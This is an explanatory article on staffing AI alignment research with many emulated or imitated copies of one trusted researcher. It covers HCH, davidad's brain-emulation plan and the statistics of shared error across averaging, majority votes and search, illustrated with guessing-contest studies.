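# Correlated Errors When Many Copies of One Trusted Researcher Do the Work

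## What does it mean to staff research with copies of one trusted person?

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe would give much of the research to software copies of one person. A project team would pick a researcher whose competence and honesty it trusts, then run many copies of that person at high speed. The copies would mostly do alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Nobody can copy a person this way yet. People take the idea seriously because AI may improve faster than ordinary human researchers can learn to control it, and because a copied human seems easier to trust than an unfamiliar mind.

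The copies would tend to be wrong about the same things. Scientists in a normal field differ in training and taste, so one often notices what another has missed. Copies of one person start with the same training and taste, so a thousand of them can agree and still be mistaken.

### Emulation and imitation

An emulation, often called an "upload", is a computer model that reproduces how a particular person's brain works, so that it thinks as that person would. An imitation is a model trained to produce the outputs a particular person would produce, regardless of how it works internally. A copy is one running instance of either.

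The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes one way to train a model to imitate people from records of their behaviour. Developers put some people in a house with a computer, show them images, video and audio, record what they type in response, and train a model to predict the typing. Once the predictions are good enough, the developers freeze the model and run many copies of it, faster than any human thinks. The post discusses imitating groups of people, but the method applies equally to a single researcher.

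Emulation would copy a person by simulating a scan of their brain. The computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad) argued for it in a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, jacobjacob. He preferred a brain scan to recorded outputs because the scan captures whatever causes the behaviour, so a simulation can predict what the person would do in a situation nobody has recorded. A model trained on outputs has to extrapolate, and may do so badly. Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, said the worry was a "humanish" system, one that looks and behaves like a person but works differently underneath.

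This also affects which errors the copies share. A good emulation inherits the person's mistakes because it inherits the machinery that makes them. An imitation inherits the mistakes that show up in the recorded work, and training can add new ones that every copy of the model shares. The discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* includes the post author's guess that an imperfect imitation would mostly lose quirks that have little to do with the task, while biases visible in anyone's routine work would survive. That sounds plausible, but a researcher's fondness for a certain kind of theory bears directly on the task, so an imitation would probably keep it.

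Neither technology exists. At the time of the 2023 dialogue, researchers had spent more than ten years trying to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and had not finished. Language models can mimic a scientist's prose, but no one has built a model that faithfully reproduces a particular scientist's judgement on problems the scientist hasn't worked on. So there are no experiments on copied researchers, and any claim about how they would err is an inference from people, institutions or existing AI models.

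### HCH, with one question followed down and back

Even if the copies existed, someone would have to organise them. The best-known scheme is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a thought experiment that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. In it, a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano meant it as a precise way of specifying what a person would conclude after a great deal of careful thought.

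An AI company asks a trusted researcher, Rosa, whether it can rely on a new model to review software for security flaws. The top copy of Rosa splits this into two questions and sends each to a copy one level down. The first copy gets "How many flaws did the model catch in testing?" The second gets "Is there anything in the model's history that would make it approve bad code?" This copy knows only what Rosa knows plus the question she was sent. She decides she needs one more fact, so she asks the next level down, "Did training ever reward the model for finishing reviews quickly?"

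The copy at the bottom reads the training records, finds that one phase did reward speed, and reports this without consulting anybody. The copy above her concludes that the model probably skims long files, and reports that upward. The testing copy reports that the model caught 94 of 100 flaws engineers had planted. The top copy combines the two reports and tells the company to use the model for short files and have an engineer reread the long ones.

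That is a sensible answer, and dividing the work helped. But suppose Rosa has never considered that planted flaws might be easier to spot than real ones. Then the top copy doesn't ask the copies below her about it, and the testing copy sees nothing odd in "94 of 100" because she is Rosa too. Adding more levels wouldn't change that unless one of the copies happened to think of it.

The tree grows very quickly. If every copy works for a day and asks ten questions, three levels take 111 days of work and ten levels take more than a billion. Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can break hard questions into easier ones, treats HCH as a limiting case in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, where the total number of calls to the person is first capped and the cap is then removed. Ought also described a simpler arrangement in which each instance works for a while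 and leaves notes for the next. The two arrangements organise the work quite differently, but the same person fills every position in both.

### davidad's plan

Unlike HCH, which takes the copies for granted, davidad's plan is about making them. Technicians would slice a human brain and expand the tissue to eleven times its size in each direction, so that light microscopes can resolve the connections between neurons. They would also attach fluorescent labels to proteins in the cell membranes, because those proteins affect how each neuron responds to its inputs, and then image everything.

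A scan of dead tissue doesn't show how the tissue behaved when it was alive, so the plan includes parallel work on organoids, small lumps of human neural tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record an organoid's activity while it is alive, scan it afterwards in the same way as the brain, and train a model to predict the activity from the scan. Applying that model to the whole-brain scan would produce a system of equations for a computer to run.

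In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* davidad gave about a 70 percent chance that the membrane proteins would be a blocker. He estimated that the microscopes alone would cost more than $100 billion, but thought that with unlimited funding the plan might produce human emulations before 2040. One listed limitation is that if the simulation fails to reproduce how connections between neurons change with experience, the result might resemble the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories. Such a copy could read a correction to its work, agree with it, and then forget it.

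The plan offers speed. The organiser of the dialogue contrasted it with efforts to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive, whereas this plan would "simply" run the researchers faster. Salamon gave an example in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. The United States had a lead of about four years on the atomic bomb. A project with a similar lead in emulation, running its emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures.

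The plan uses the plural "researchers", and nothing in it requires them all to be copies of one person. Copying only one person is a further choice, and people have argued for it.

### Why one person?

Most of that case is about trust, but work on fast copying came first. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considered what would follow if people could duplicate minds quickly before anyone had built human-level AI, though it focused more on wages and evolution than on research. Shulman (2010) later made the argument about trust in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Every copy made from a saved emulation starts out with that emulation's motives and loyalties. Examiners could therefore put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect the running software directly, and apply the results to every later copy.

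Vetting means examining a person's competence, honesty and motives before relying on copies of that person. Salamon pointed out that the examiners could restart the same person from the beginning and test again. An ordinary employer can't do that, since a job candidate remembers the first interview. Vetting a hundred different people to the same depth would take roughly a hundred times the work, and one mistake might let someone dangerous in.

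New experiences could change a copy after the examination, as they change people. Shulman proposed ending each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the saved state, provided the person had agreed to this beforehand.

The person's track record is another attraction. A researcher with twenty years of published work has left evidence of which of her predictions held up and which kinds of problem she handles well. A newly trained AI system has no comparable record, and Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity for this sort of reason. But the researcher built her record at normal speed, among colleagues who reviewed her papers and talked her out of some ideas, so it is much weaker evidence of how she would perform working only with copies of herself.

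Using copies could also make coordination easier. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that the cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than the workforce and so limits how large a firm can get, while copies of one AI would largely escape this limit. Copies of a person who share her aims should benefit similarly, since they have less reason to hoard credit or slant a report to make a rival look bad. Sceptics accept this but think it covers only part of the problem. A copy who has spent two weeks on a sub-question knows things that other copies don't, and somebody has to work out what is worth passing on, as happens even in small firms whose staff all want the same thing.

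These advantages mainly help ensure that the copies mean well and will keep meaning well. They do much less to ensure that the copies are right, and some of the measures make mistakes last longer. Restarting a copy from a saved state stops its values from drifting, but also erases whatever it had learned about its bad habits, unless it wrote that down and the next copy believes the note. Shulman also suggested saving the emulation at a moment of peak productivity and using that state for every short job. The copies would then share the person's mood and hunches from that moment, as well as her lasting opinions.

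### Four ways of being wrong

An everyday example helps separate several kinds of error. Rosa is guessing how long it takes to drive to the airport and reach the gate. The true answer is 60 minutes.

Some days the researcher says 40 and some days 50. This is random noise, meaning error that varies between attempts by the same person. Averaging over many copies removes it, as long as the copies make separate attempts.

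Rosa's guesses average 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes short. Suppose that people in general guess 55, because nearly everyone forgets the walk from the car park. Those 5 missing minutes are common bias, an error that everyone in a population shares and that averaging over different people doesn't remove. Rosa's other 10 minutes come from her belief that she is a fast driver. They are personal bias, an error that one person makes consistently and others need not share. A thousand copies of Rosa will settle very firmly on 45, while a thousand different people will settle on 55, which is closer to the correct 60.

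A blind spot is a kind of problem that a person reliably gets wrong, or a possibility that person doesn't consider. Say the airport road closes for a market on the first Sunday of each month, and Rosa never thinks about road closures. On that Sunday, every copy of her misses the flight. Averaging the copies' guesses doesn't help, because none of them allows for the closure. The planted flaws in the HCH example were a blind spot of this sort.

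### Would the originals have failed too?

Supporters of imitation reply that if human researchers could solve the alignment problem at all, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them, with more time and more copies, could solve it too. If the imitation would end up believing something foolish, they argue, the researchers would eventually have believed it as well. On this view, the copies' mistakes are no argument against using copies, because the researchers would make the same mistakes more slowly.

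At least one defender of the reply has listed some exceptions to it. The copies may work under worse conditions than the originals. A copy in HCH might get two weeks and then have to fit everything into a written answer, whereas a researcher carries over from day to day years of intuition they can only partly put into words. Building a reliable imitation may also be harder than solving the problem some other way, or the project may start so late that little time remains.

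An imitation can be "reliable" in the sense that it closely matches a person, mistakes included. The discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes a system that keeps a range of hypotheses about how the imitated people behave, and hands a decision back to them whenever it expects to learn more than some small amount ε from watching them decide. Otherwise, the gap between its predictions and their actual behaviour is guaranteed to stay under ε/p, where p is the probability the system gives to the hypothesis that correctly describes them. The gap is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This guarantee covers only how well the system matches the people. If Rosa would get a question wrong, a perfect imitation of her gets it wrong too, and handing the question back to her doesn't help.

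Critics also object that HCH is a psychological monoculture. In a monoculture, many decisions rest on the same person, model or method, so its failures occur everywhere at once. Supporters argue from what a group of researchers could achieve together. That argument works well enough for an imitation of the whole group. For copies of a single member, it shows only that they will do about as well as she would have done alone with a great deal of time. To reach the original conclusion, supporters must also assume that one person with enough time could achieve whatever the group could.

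Some supporters accept that addition outright. They think a person above some threshold of general reasoning ability can eventually work out anything, and that copies supply the time. One illustration imagines a bright person who knows only arithmetic proving Fermat's Last Theorem after two billion years of reflection. This may well be right about Fermat, because the prover can find wrong steps by rechecking the proof. It is much less clear that extra time helps with questions such as which approach to alignment deserves the next ten years. A researcher weighs the answer to such a question using the same tastes that produced it, so more time might only make Rosa more confident.

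Supporters can also point out that communities share errors, which limits the monoculture objection. When nearly everyone in a field forgets the car park, a hundred different researchers will forget it too, so replacing them with a hundred copies of Rosa makes that error no worse. The objection applies to Rosa's personal biases and to the blind spots her colleagues don't share. The larger the share of research errors that come from these sources, the more protection against error a project loses by giving up the variety of a community.

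## How much does adding more copies improve the answer?

If a project averages the copies' estimates, the first few extra copies improve the answer, but adding more after about ten helps little. How accurate the average is by then depends on how much of the person's error the copies share. The arithmetic is different if the project counts votes or searches the copies' answers for one that works. The mathematics applies to copies of a person wherever its assumptions hold, but the numbers below are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for a real researcher.

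### Averaging estimates

Rosa's guesses about the trip to the airport average 45 minutes, but the true answer is 60. Each copy's guess is the truth, plus a fixed error b, plus a random error that changes from copy to copy. For Rosa, b is −15. If she guesses 40 half the time and 50 the other half, her random error is either −5 or +5 minutes, and its variance σ², the average of its square, is 25.

The average of n copies' guesses misses the truth by b plus the average of n random errors. Squaring that gives three terms: b², the square of the averaged random error, and twice the product of the two. The product comes to zero over many trials, because the random errors are positive as often as negative. The averaged random error has variance σ²/n, because separate errors partly cancel. So:

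expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The first term is bias and the second is variance, and only the second shrinks as n grows. One copy of Rosa has an expected squared error of 225 + 25 = 250. Ten copies reduce it to 227.5, and a thousand to 225.025.

Different people do better, because their personal biases partly cancel too. Rosa's guesses average 15 minutes too low, and five of those minutes are common bias. Suppose half of all people guess 10 minutes below the general average of 55, as Rosa does, and the other half guess 10 minutes above it. Personal bias then has a variance of 100 across people, and the expected squared error for n strangers is 25 + (100 + 25)/n. For five strangers it is 50, far lower than for a thousand Rosas, even though about half of the strangers are individually as inaccurate as she is.

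The σ²/n term also assumes that the copies' random errors are independent. If every copy starts from the same saved moment, as Shulman suggested for short jobs, the effect of Rosa's mood at that moment becomes part of b² instead of σ².

### The effective number of judges

The airport question is one of thousands a project would ask. Rosa's fixed error will make the copies' answers too high on some questions and too low on others, and when one copy is badly off, the rest tend to be off in the same direction. The error correlation r measures this tendency. If the airport question is typical, the error that every copy repeats makes up 225 of the 250 points of squared error, so r is 0.9.

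Take n judges whose errors each have variance v and correlate with each other at r. Squaring the sum of their errors gives n squared terms, worth v each on average, and n(n−1) cross products, worth rv each. Dividing by n² gives the squared error of the average:

(v/n) × (1 + (n−1)r)

Independent judges of the same quality, m of them, would have a squared error of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

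m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources with normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
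| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

At r = 0.9, a thousand copies of Rosa are about as accurate as 1.1 independent judges who are each as good as she is. For the strangers at the airport, common bias accounts for 25 of the average squared error of 150, so r is one sixth, and no number of strangers can be more accurate than six independent judges who are each as good as one stranger.

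Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derived the same expression without assuming normal errors. Their result for what each further forecaster adds implies that k judges achieve a fraction 1 − 1/k of the maximum possible improvement from averaging. Two judges achieve half of it and ten achieve 90 percent, whatever r is. The correlation affects only the size of that maximum. For professional forecasts of US growth, where they estimate r at about 0.8, no panel could cut the squared error by more than about a fifth.

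The ceiling assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which analyzes panels of language-model judges, warns against treating the ceiling as a bound for every pattern of correlation. Copies of one person probably fit the assumption better than different people do, because every pair of copies starts out equally alike.

A low r isn't good in itself. If Rosa were tired, her random errors would grow and r would fall, but the average of many copies would be no better because b would be the same. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's estimate as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence plus noise. When two experts weigh the same evidence identically, as copies would, the correlation between their estimates is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noise-free judgement.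 So in this model, copies can become less correlated by being noisier, which doesn't improve their average, or by looking at different evidence, which might.

### Counting votes

Projects often need a decision, such as whether to release a model, rather than a number. Condorcet proved the classic result about majority votes in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same probability above one half of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the (odd) number of voters rises.

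Adding copies improves the answer quickly if each copy is right more than half the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable organisations out of unreliable problem-solvers, shows that the majority of n independent voters is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), where p is each voter's chance of being right. If each voter is right 72 percent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is wrong fewer than six times in 100,000. If p is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong.

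Copies of Rosa wouldn't be independent voters, even if they voted in secret from separate rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other still share evidence, concepts and methods, so a clue that misleads one will probably mislead others. Copies would share nearly all their evidence, concepts and methods.

On a given problem, every copy has the same chance of being right and the copies differ only by random noise, so by Condorcet's theorem a large vote gets the problem right if that chance is above one half and wrong if it is below. Across all problems, a very large vote therefore fails only on those where each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, and on half of any where the chances are even. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann published a jury theorem with this limit in 2013, and Aksu proves a version for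 voters who share causes of error.

### A worked example

Suppose Rosa is right 90 percent of the time on 70 percent of problems. She has a blind spot on the other 30 percent of problems, where she is right only 30 percent of the time. Overall, one copy is right 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 percent of the time.

| Copies voting | Right on ordinary problems | Right on blind-spot problems | Right overall |
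|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 74.3% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 7.8% | 72.3% |
| 13 | nearly 100% | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 70.0% |

Three copies do a little better than one, mostly because they catch each other's slips on ordinary problems. Beyond that, the gains on ordinary problems run out, while the vote becomes less likely to get blind-spot problems right by luck. By thirteen copies, the vote is less accurate than a single copy, and a very large vote is right 70 percent of the time. When a very large vote is wrong, about 70 percent of the copies back the wrong answer, which would look like a comfortable majority to anyone unaware of the blind spot.

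This decline isn't inevitable. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, larger votes do better if voters meet a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "tendency to competence". A voter's chance of being right must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Rosa doesn't meet this condition, because her chance is 20 points below one half on three problems in ten and never exactly 20 points above. She would meet it if she were right only 10 percent of the time on those bad problems. One copy would then score 66 percent and a huge vote 70 percent. Voting would help her more in that case because she would have fewer lucky right answers to lose.

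A vote can be very accurate even when the copies' errors are correlated. For example, a researcher might be right 95 percent of the time on half of all problems and 55 percent on the rest. The copies' errors would have a correlation of about 0.2, so the effective number of judges would stay below five however many copies voted. Yet a vote of several thousand copies would get nearly everything right, because the researcher is more likely to be right than wrong on every problem. The effective number describes how much the vote share varies across problems, and that share can vary widely while staying above one half. Copying therefore works very well for a researcher whose weakness is hesitation, but fails for one with settled wrong opinions.

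Most people presumably face problems that range from easy to hopeless. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model where a hidden score determines each vote, and a shared, normally distributed component raises or lowers all the scores together. However many voters there are, the majority's error rate stays above Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the chance that a single voter is right, and ρ is the correlation between the scores. If each voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of voters is still wrong about 5 percent of the time when ρ is 0.25, 12 percent when it is 0.5 and 19 percent when it is 0.9. Repeated runs of a single language model, the closest thing to copies in their study, had a median ρ of 1.00.

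Suppose different people replace the copies of Rosa. Each has a settled view on every problem, right on 70 percent and wrong on 30 percent, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three is right 78.4 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 92 percent. Rosa's huge vote scored 70 percent, so one of these people is as accurate as an unlimited number of Rosas, and three are more accurate than any number of copies.

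Assuming that errors are independent overstates the benefit of adding people, because researchers read the same papers and some problems are hard for everybody. Suppose that 10 percent of all problems are too hard for everyone, and that each person's other errors are independent. Eleven people then score about 88 percent, and adding more people can never raise the score above 90 percent.

### What agreement is worth

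In Rosa's case the copies agree more when they are right (about 90 to 10) than when they are wrong (about 70 to 30), so someone who knew that could treat a 70–30 split as a warning. With other numbers, unanimity is the warning sign. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated every possible outcome for nine voters who each err 20 percent of the time in most cases. In one case in ten, flawed shared evidence raises each voter's error rate to 90 percent. The majority is wrong in 11.75 percent of all cases, but a unanimous vote is wrong 24.28 percent of the time. Nine voters who are each 80 percent reliable all agree on the right answer only about 13 percent of the time, while nine misled voters all agree on the wrong answer about 39 percent of the time, so unanimous votes come disproportionately from the cases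 with flawed evidence.

If the error rate in the bad cases is 80 percent instead, unanimous votes are wrong only 10 percent of the time, slightly less often than votes in general. A project can't tell from the margin which situation it is in. It would need a record of how the copies voted on problems whose answers were established another way.

### Judging and searching

So far the copies have been judging, which means that each gives an answer and the project can't tell which answers are right. When the project can tell, it is searching, and one right answer is enough. If each copy has probability p of finding a right answer, at least one of n copies will find one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On Rosa's blind-spot problems p is 30 percent, so ten copies find a right answer 97 percent of the time, even though a vote among a very large number of copies is almost always wrong.

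This makes copies well suited to work such as proving theorems or finding a bug that makes a program crash. They can find even very rare ideas, because if each copy has a small chance p of success, about 3/p copies give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If one copy in a thousand would think of the right approach, three thousand copies will probably be enough. If Rosa would never think of it, p is zero and adding copies doesn't help.

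The 97 percent also depends on a perfect check. Aksu shows how to account for an imperfect one whose errors are independent of whatever made the answer wrong. The odds that a passing answer is right equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the rate at which the check passes right answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If a check passes 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, that ratio is four. Rosa's odds on a blind-spot problem then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, so an answer that passes is right 63 percent of the time. A second check of the same quality would raise that to 87 percent, but only if it brought new evidence instead of rereading the same evidence.

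More copies make it more likely that some answer passes the check, but they don't raise the 63 percent chance that a passing answer is right. This becomes dangerous when p is zero, because every answer that passes is then wrong. If ten copies propose ten different wrong answers and the check errs independently on each, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one passes.

When nobody can check an answer outright, it may still be possible to compare the arguments for it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, located the steps at which several language models' arguments diverged and had another model judge the branches there. On problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, counting votes scores zero by definition. Comparing the branches recovered the right answer on 65 percent of such problems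 in a set of school mathematics questions and 82 percent in a set from mathematics competitions. However, the judging model had trained on examples with known answers, and on each problem at least one model had already found the right answer. Neither condition would be guaranteed for copies of Rosa working on an open research question.

HCH adds copies in yet another way, by splitting a question into parts, and here shared errors can do less harm than independent ones. Suppose an answer needs ten parts and each is right 95 percent of the time. All ten are right only 60 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but 95 percent of the time if the copies always fail together. This advantage applies only when every part has to be right and nobody is checking, which is a risky way to organise research whoever does the work.

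### When disagreement pays

A team of different people usually disagrees more than a team of copies, and for averages there is an exact account of what the disagreement is worth. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks in the 1990s. Write each member's error as the member's distance from the group average plus the group average's distance from the truth. Square this and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because distances from an average add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is:

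squared error of the group = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Disagreement here means the members' average squared distance from the group's answer, which Krogh and Vedelsby call "ambiguity". The equation holds on every question, whether or not the members' errors are independent.

Three copies of Rosa guess that a 60-minute trip to the airport will take 40, 45 and 50 minutes. Their average squared error is about 242. Subtracting their disagreement (the variance of their guesses), which is about 17, gives 225, the squared error of their average guess. Three different people guess 45, 55 and 65. Their average squared error is about 92 and their disagreement is about 67, so the squared error of their average guess is 25. If the members of a group are identical, there is no disagreement to subtract. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks carry no more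 information than one.

More disagreement does not always reduce the group's error, because the two terms on the right usually rise and fall together. If someone who guesses 110 replaces the person who guessed 65, disagreement rises from about 67 to 817, but the members' average squared error rises even more, to 917, so the group's error goes up from 25 to 100. Krogh and Vedelsby met the same trade-off when they made five networks disagree more by withholding different training examples from each, which also made each network less accurate. In the experiment they reported, withholding 40 of the 200 examples left the group's error unchanged. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it.

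When a project decides by majority vote, we can calculate how accurate independent colleagues must be to improve on copies of a trusted researcher. Suppose Rosa's settled view is right 70 percent of the time and the project adds two colleagues, each right with probability q, with all three erring independently. The colleagues change the outcome only when both vote against her. That helps when she is wrong and they are right, with probability 0.3q², and hurts when she is right and they are wrong, with probability 0.7(1 − q)². The two probabilities are equal when q is about 60 percent, so colleagues ten points less accurate than Rosa do about as well as copies of her. They would need to be right 75 percent of the time if she were right 90 percent of the time, and 91 percent if she were right 99 percent, so colleagues who improve on copies are harder to find when the trusted researcher is more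 accurate.

Adding colleagues is even less likely to improve the answer when they share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best language model on a panel outperformed the panel's majority vote, because the other judges were weaker and largely repeated each other. A project could give the best judge's vote more weight if it knew which judge that was. Krogh and Vedelsby show that when the weights are chosen to minimise the group's error, a member who is too inaccurate, or too similar to the others, can get a weight of zero.

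## How much of a researcher's error is personal and repeatable?

In simple guessing tasks, roughly two thirds of the variation around the crowd's average guess is personal bias, and the rest is random noise. Researchers estimated this by comparing repeated guesses by the same person with guesses by different people. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for research, which would mean giving a scientist the same problem repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts. The nearest substitutes are studies in which many teams each analysed the same data once. They show how much competent researchers differ, but they can't separate a team's settled habits from chance.

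### A guessing contest with 1.2 million entries

In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container. The container held 12,564 imitation pearls in the first year and more than 22,000 objects in each of the other two. Whoever came closest won €100,000 or a share of it. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all of the roughly 1.2 million entries. Around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once, and the casino gave them no hints between guesses.

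Many guesses were very far off, so the researchers measured error by dividing each guess by the true number and taking the logarithm. On this scale, guessing half the true number is as bad as guessing double, and a squared error of 3 means missing by a factor of between five and six. Among people who guessed at least twice in 2013, the average squared error was 3.12 for first guesses and 2.73 for second guesses. Averaging each player's two guesses lowered it to 2.47, so guessing again helped a little.

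Asking a different person helped more than asking the same person again. The researchers calculated how many people, guessing once each, it would take to match an unlimited number of guesses from one person. With the guesses in the order players made them, the answer was between 1.59 and 2.06, depending on the year and the group of players. Some of one person's improvement came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. When the researchers removed the learning by averaging each player's guesses in random order, the answer fell to between 1.46 and 1.57, so on average two people guessing once each would be more accurate than one person guessing any number of times.

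The ratio of bias to noise follows from the same split of errors as in the airport example. With common bias μ, personal bias of variance τ² and random noise of variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

unlimited guesses from one person: μ² + τ²

one guess each from T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

These are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². If T is about 1.5, the variance of personal bias (τ²) is about twice the variance of noise (σ²). In the invented airport example, it was four times as large. With T at 1.5, the errors in two guesses by the same person have a correlation r of τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about 2/3, so the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/r, or about 1.5.

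That r leaves out common bias, but including it makes little difference here. Even in 2015, the worst year, when the typical guess was 86 percent too high, common bias made up only about a tenth of individual players' squared error because they missed by so much more. Including it for that year raises r to about 0.7.

The contest may have made people look noisier than they are. Only the closest guess won, so someone with five entries had a reason to spread them out instead of submitting a best guess five times. If many players did this, r for sincere guesses is higher than 2/3, and unlimited guesses from one person are worth even less.

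### What waiting does

Players could enter up to five guesses at once or spread them over several weeks. When players entered their first two guesses together, the correlation between the guesses was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent. When several weeks separated the guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and averaging reduced the squared error by about 30 percent. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the temporary part of the correlation halves about every eight days. They also estimated that averaging unlimited guesses from one person, even with endless waits between them, would reduce error by no more than averaging one guess each from 1.75 to 1.99 people. Players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

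Some of what looks like personal bias on a single afternoon is therefore temporary. It could come from remembering an earlier guess, or from a way of judging the container that the player later drops. But about half of the variation between players remained weeks later.

Laboratory experiments give similar figures. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler revived interest in the subject with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After answering all eight, people were asked without warning for a second, different answer to each. One group of 255 people gave it immediately, and another of 173 gave it three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) with groups of 471 and 140 psychology students in Belgium. In both studies, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate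 than either guess alone, with or without the wait.

The published averages are enough to calculate r. Let e₁ and e₂ be the average squared errors of the first and second guesses, and c the average product of the two errors. The average squared error of the averaged guess is (e₁ + e₂ + 2c)/4, so that error, e₁ and e₂ together determine c, and r is c/√(e₁e₂). This version of r includes common bias.

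| Guesses | Squared error, first | Squared error, second | Squared error, average of both | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino, 2013 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 0.69 |
| Casino, 2014 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 0.71 |
| Casino, 2015 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 | 0.75 |
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
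| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

These values put the ceiling between about 1.25 and 1.8 judges. In both laboratory studies r was lower after three weeks, although Steegen and colleagues described the evidence that waiting helps as mixed. In their data, waiting significantly increased the gain over the second guess but not over the first. In Vul and Pashler's data, it significantly increased the gain over the first guess but not over the second. The instruction to give a different answer probably lowered r in every group, because nobody could repeat their first number.

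Astral Codex Ten's reader survey, reported in *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, found less benefit from second guesses. About 6,900 people estimated the distance from Paris to Moscow twice. Their first guesses were off by 918 km on average. Combining two different people's guesses reduced the error to 714 km, while combining two guesses from the same person gave 916 km with an ordinary average and 940 km with a geometric one. The survey had only one such question, so the exact figures don't mean much, but asking someone else helped far more than asking the same person again.

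### When one person was as good as a crowd

A 1930s experiment by the psychologist John Ridley Stroop came out differently. He asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, and some of them repeated the task up to 50 times. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) reports that averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging rankings from different people, so one person's errors on different days were as independent as errors made by different people.

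Herzog and Hertwig's explanation is that the weights all looked the same, so people couldn't remember their earlier rankings and be influenced by them. This is probably only part of the explanation, because ranking weights by feel also gives a person few ways to be consistently wrong. Someone estimating a number of pearls needs a method, such as counting one layer and multiplying, and a bad method gives a bad answer every time. Comparing two weights by hand needs hardly any method, so nearly all of the error is noise.

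Like Stroop's participants, a new copy of Rosa wouldn't remember the other answers, so they couldn't influence hers. But research calls for method and theory at almost every step, and every copy would have Rosa's. The pearls are therefore a better guide than the weights, and even they may understate how much error the copies would share. The casino players all looked at the same container, and van Dolder and van den Assem point out that they could differ only in how they understood the task, what they saw and how good they were at geometry. People differ in more ways in most real work, so the two researchers expect one person's repeated guesses to do even worse there relative to a crowd's.

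Skill probably raises r as well, and a project would choose Rosa because she is skilled. People who practise an estimation task with feedback become more accurate, but they also tend to settle on nearly the same answer each time, which leaves little noise for averaging to remove.

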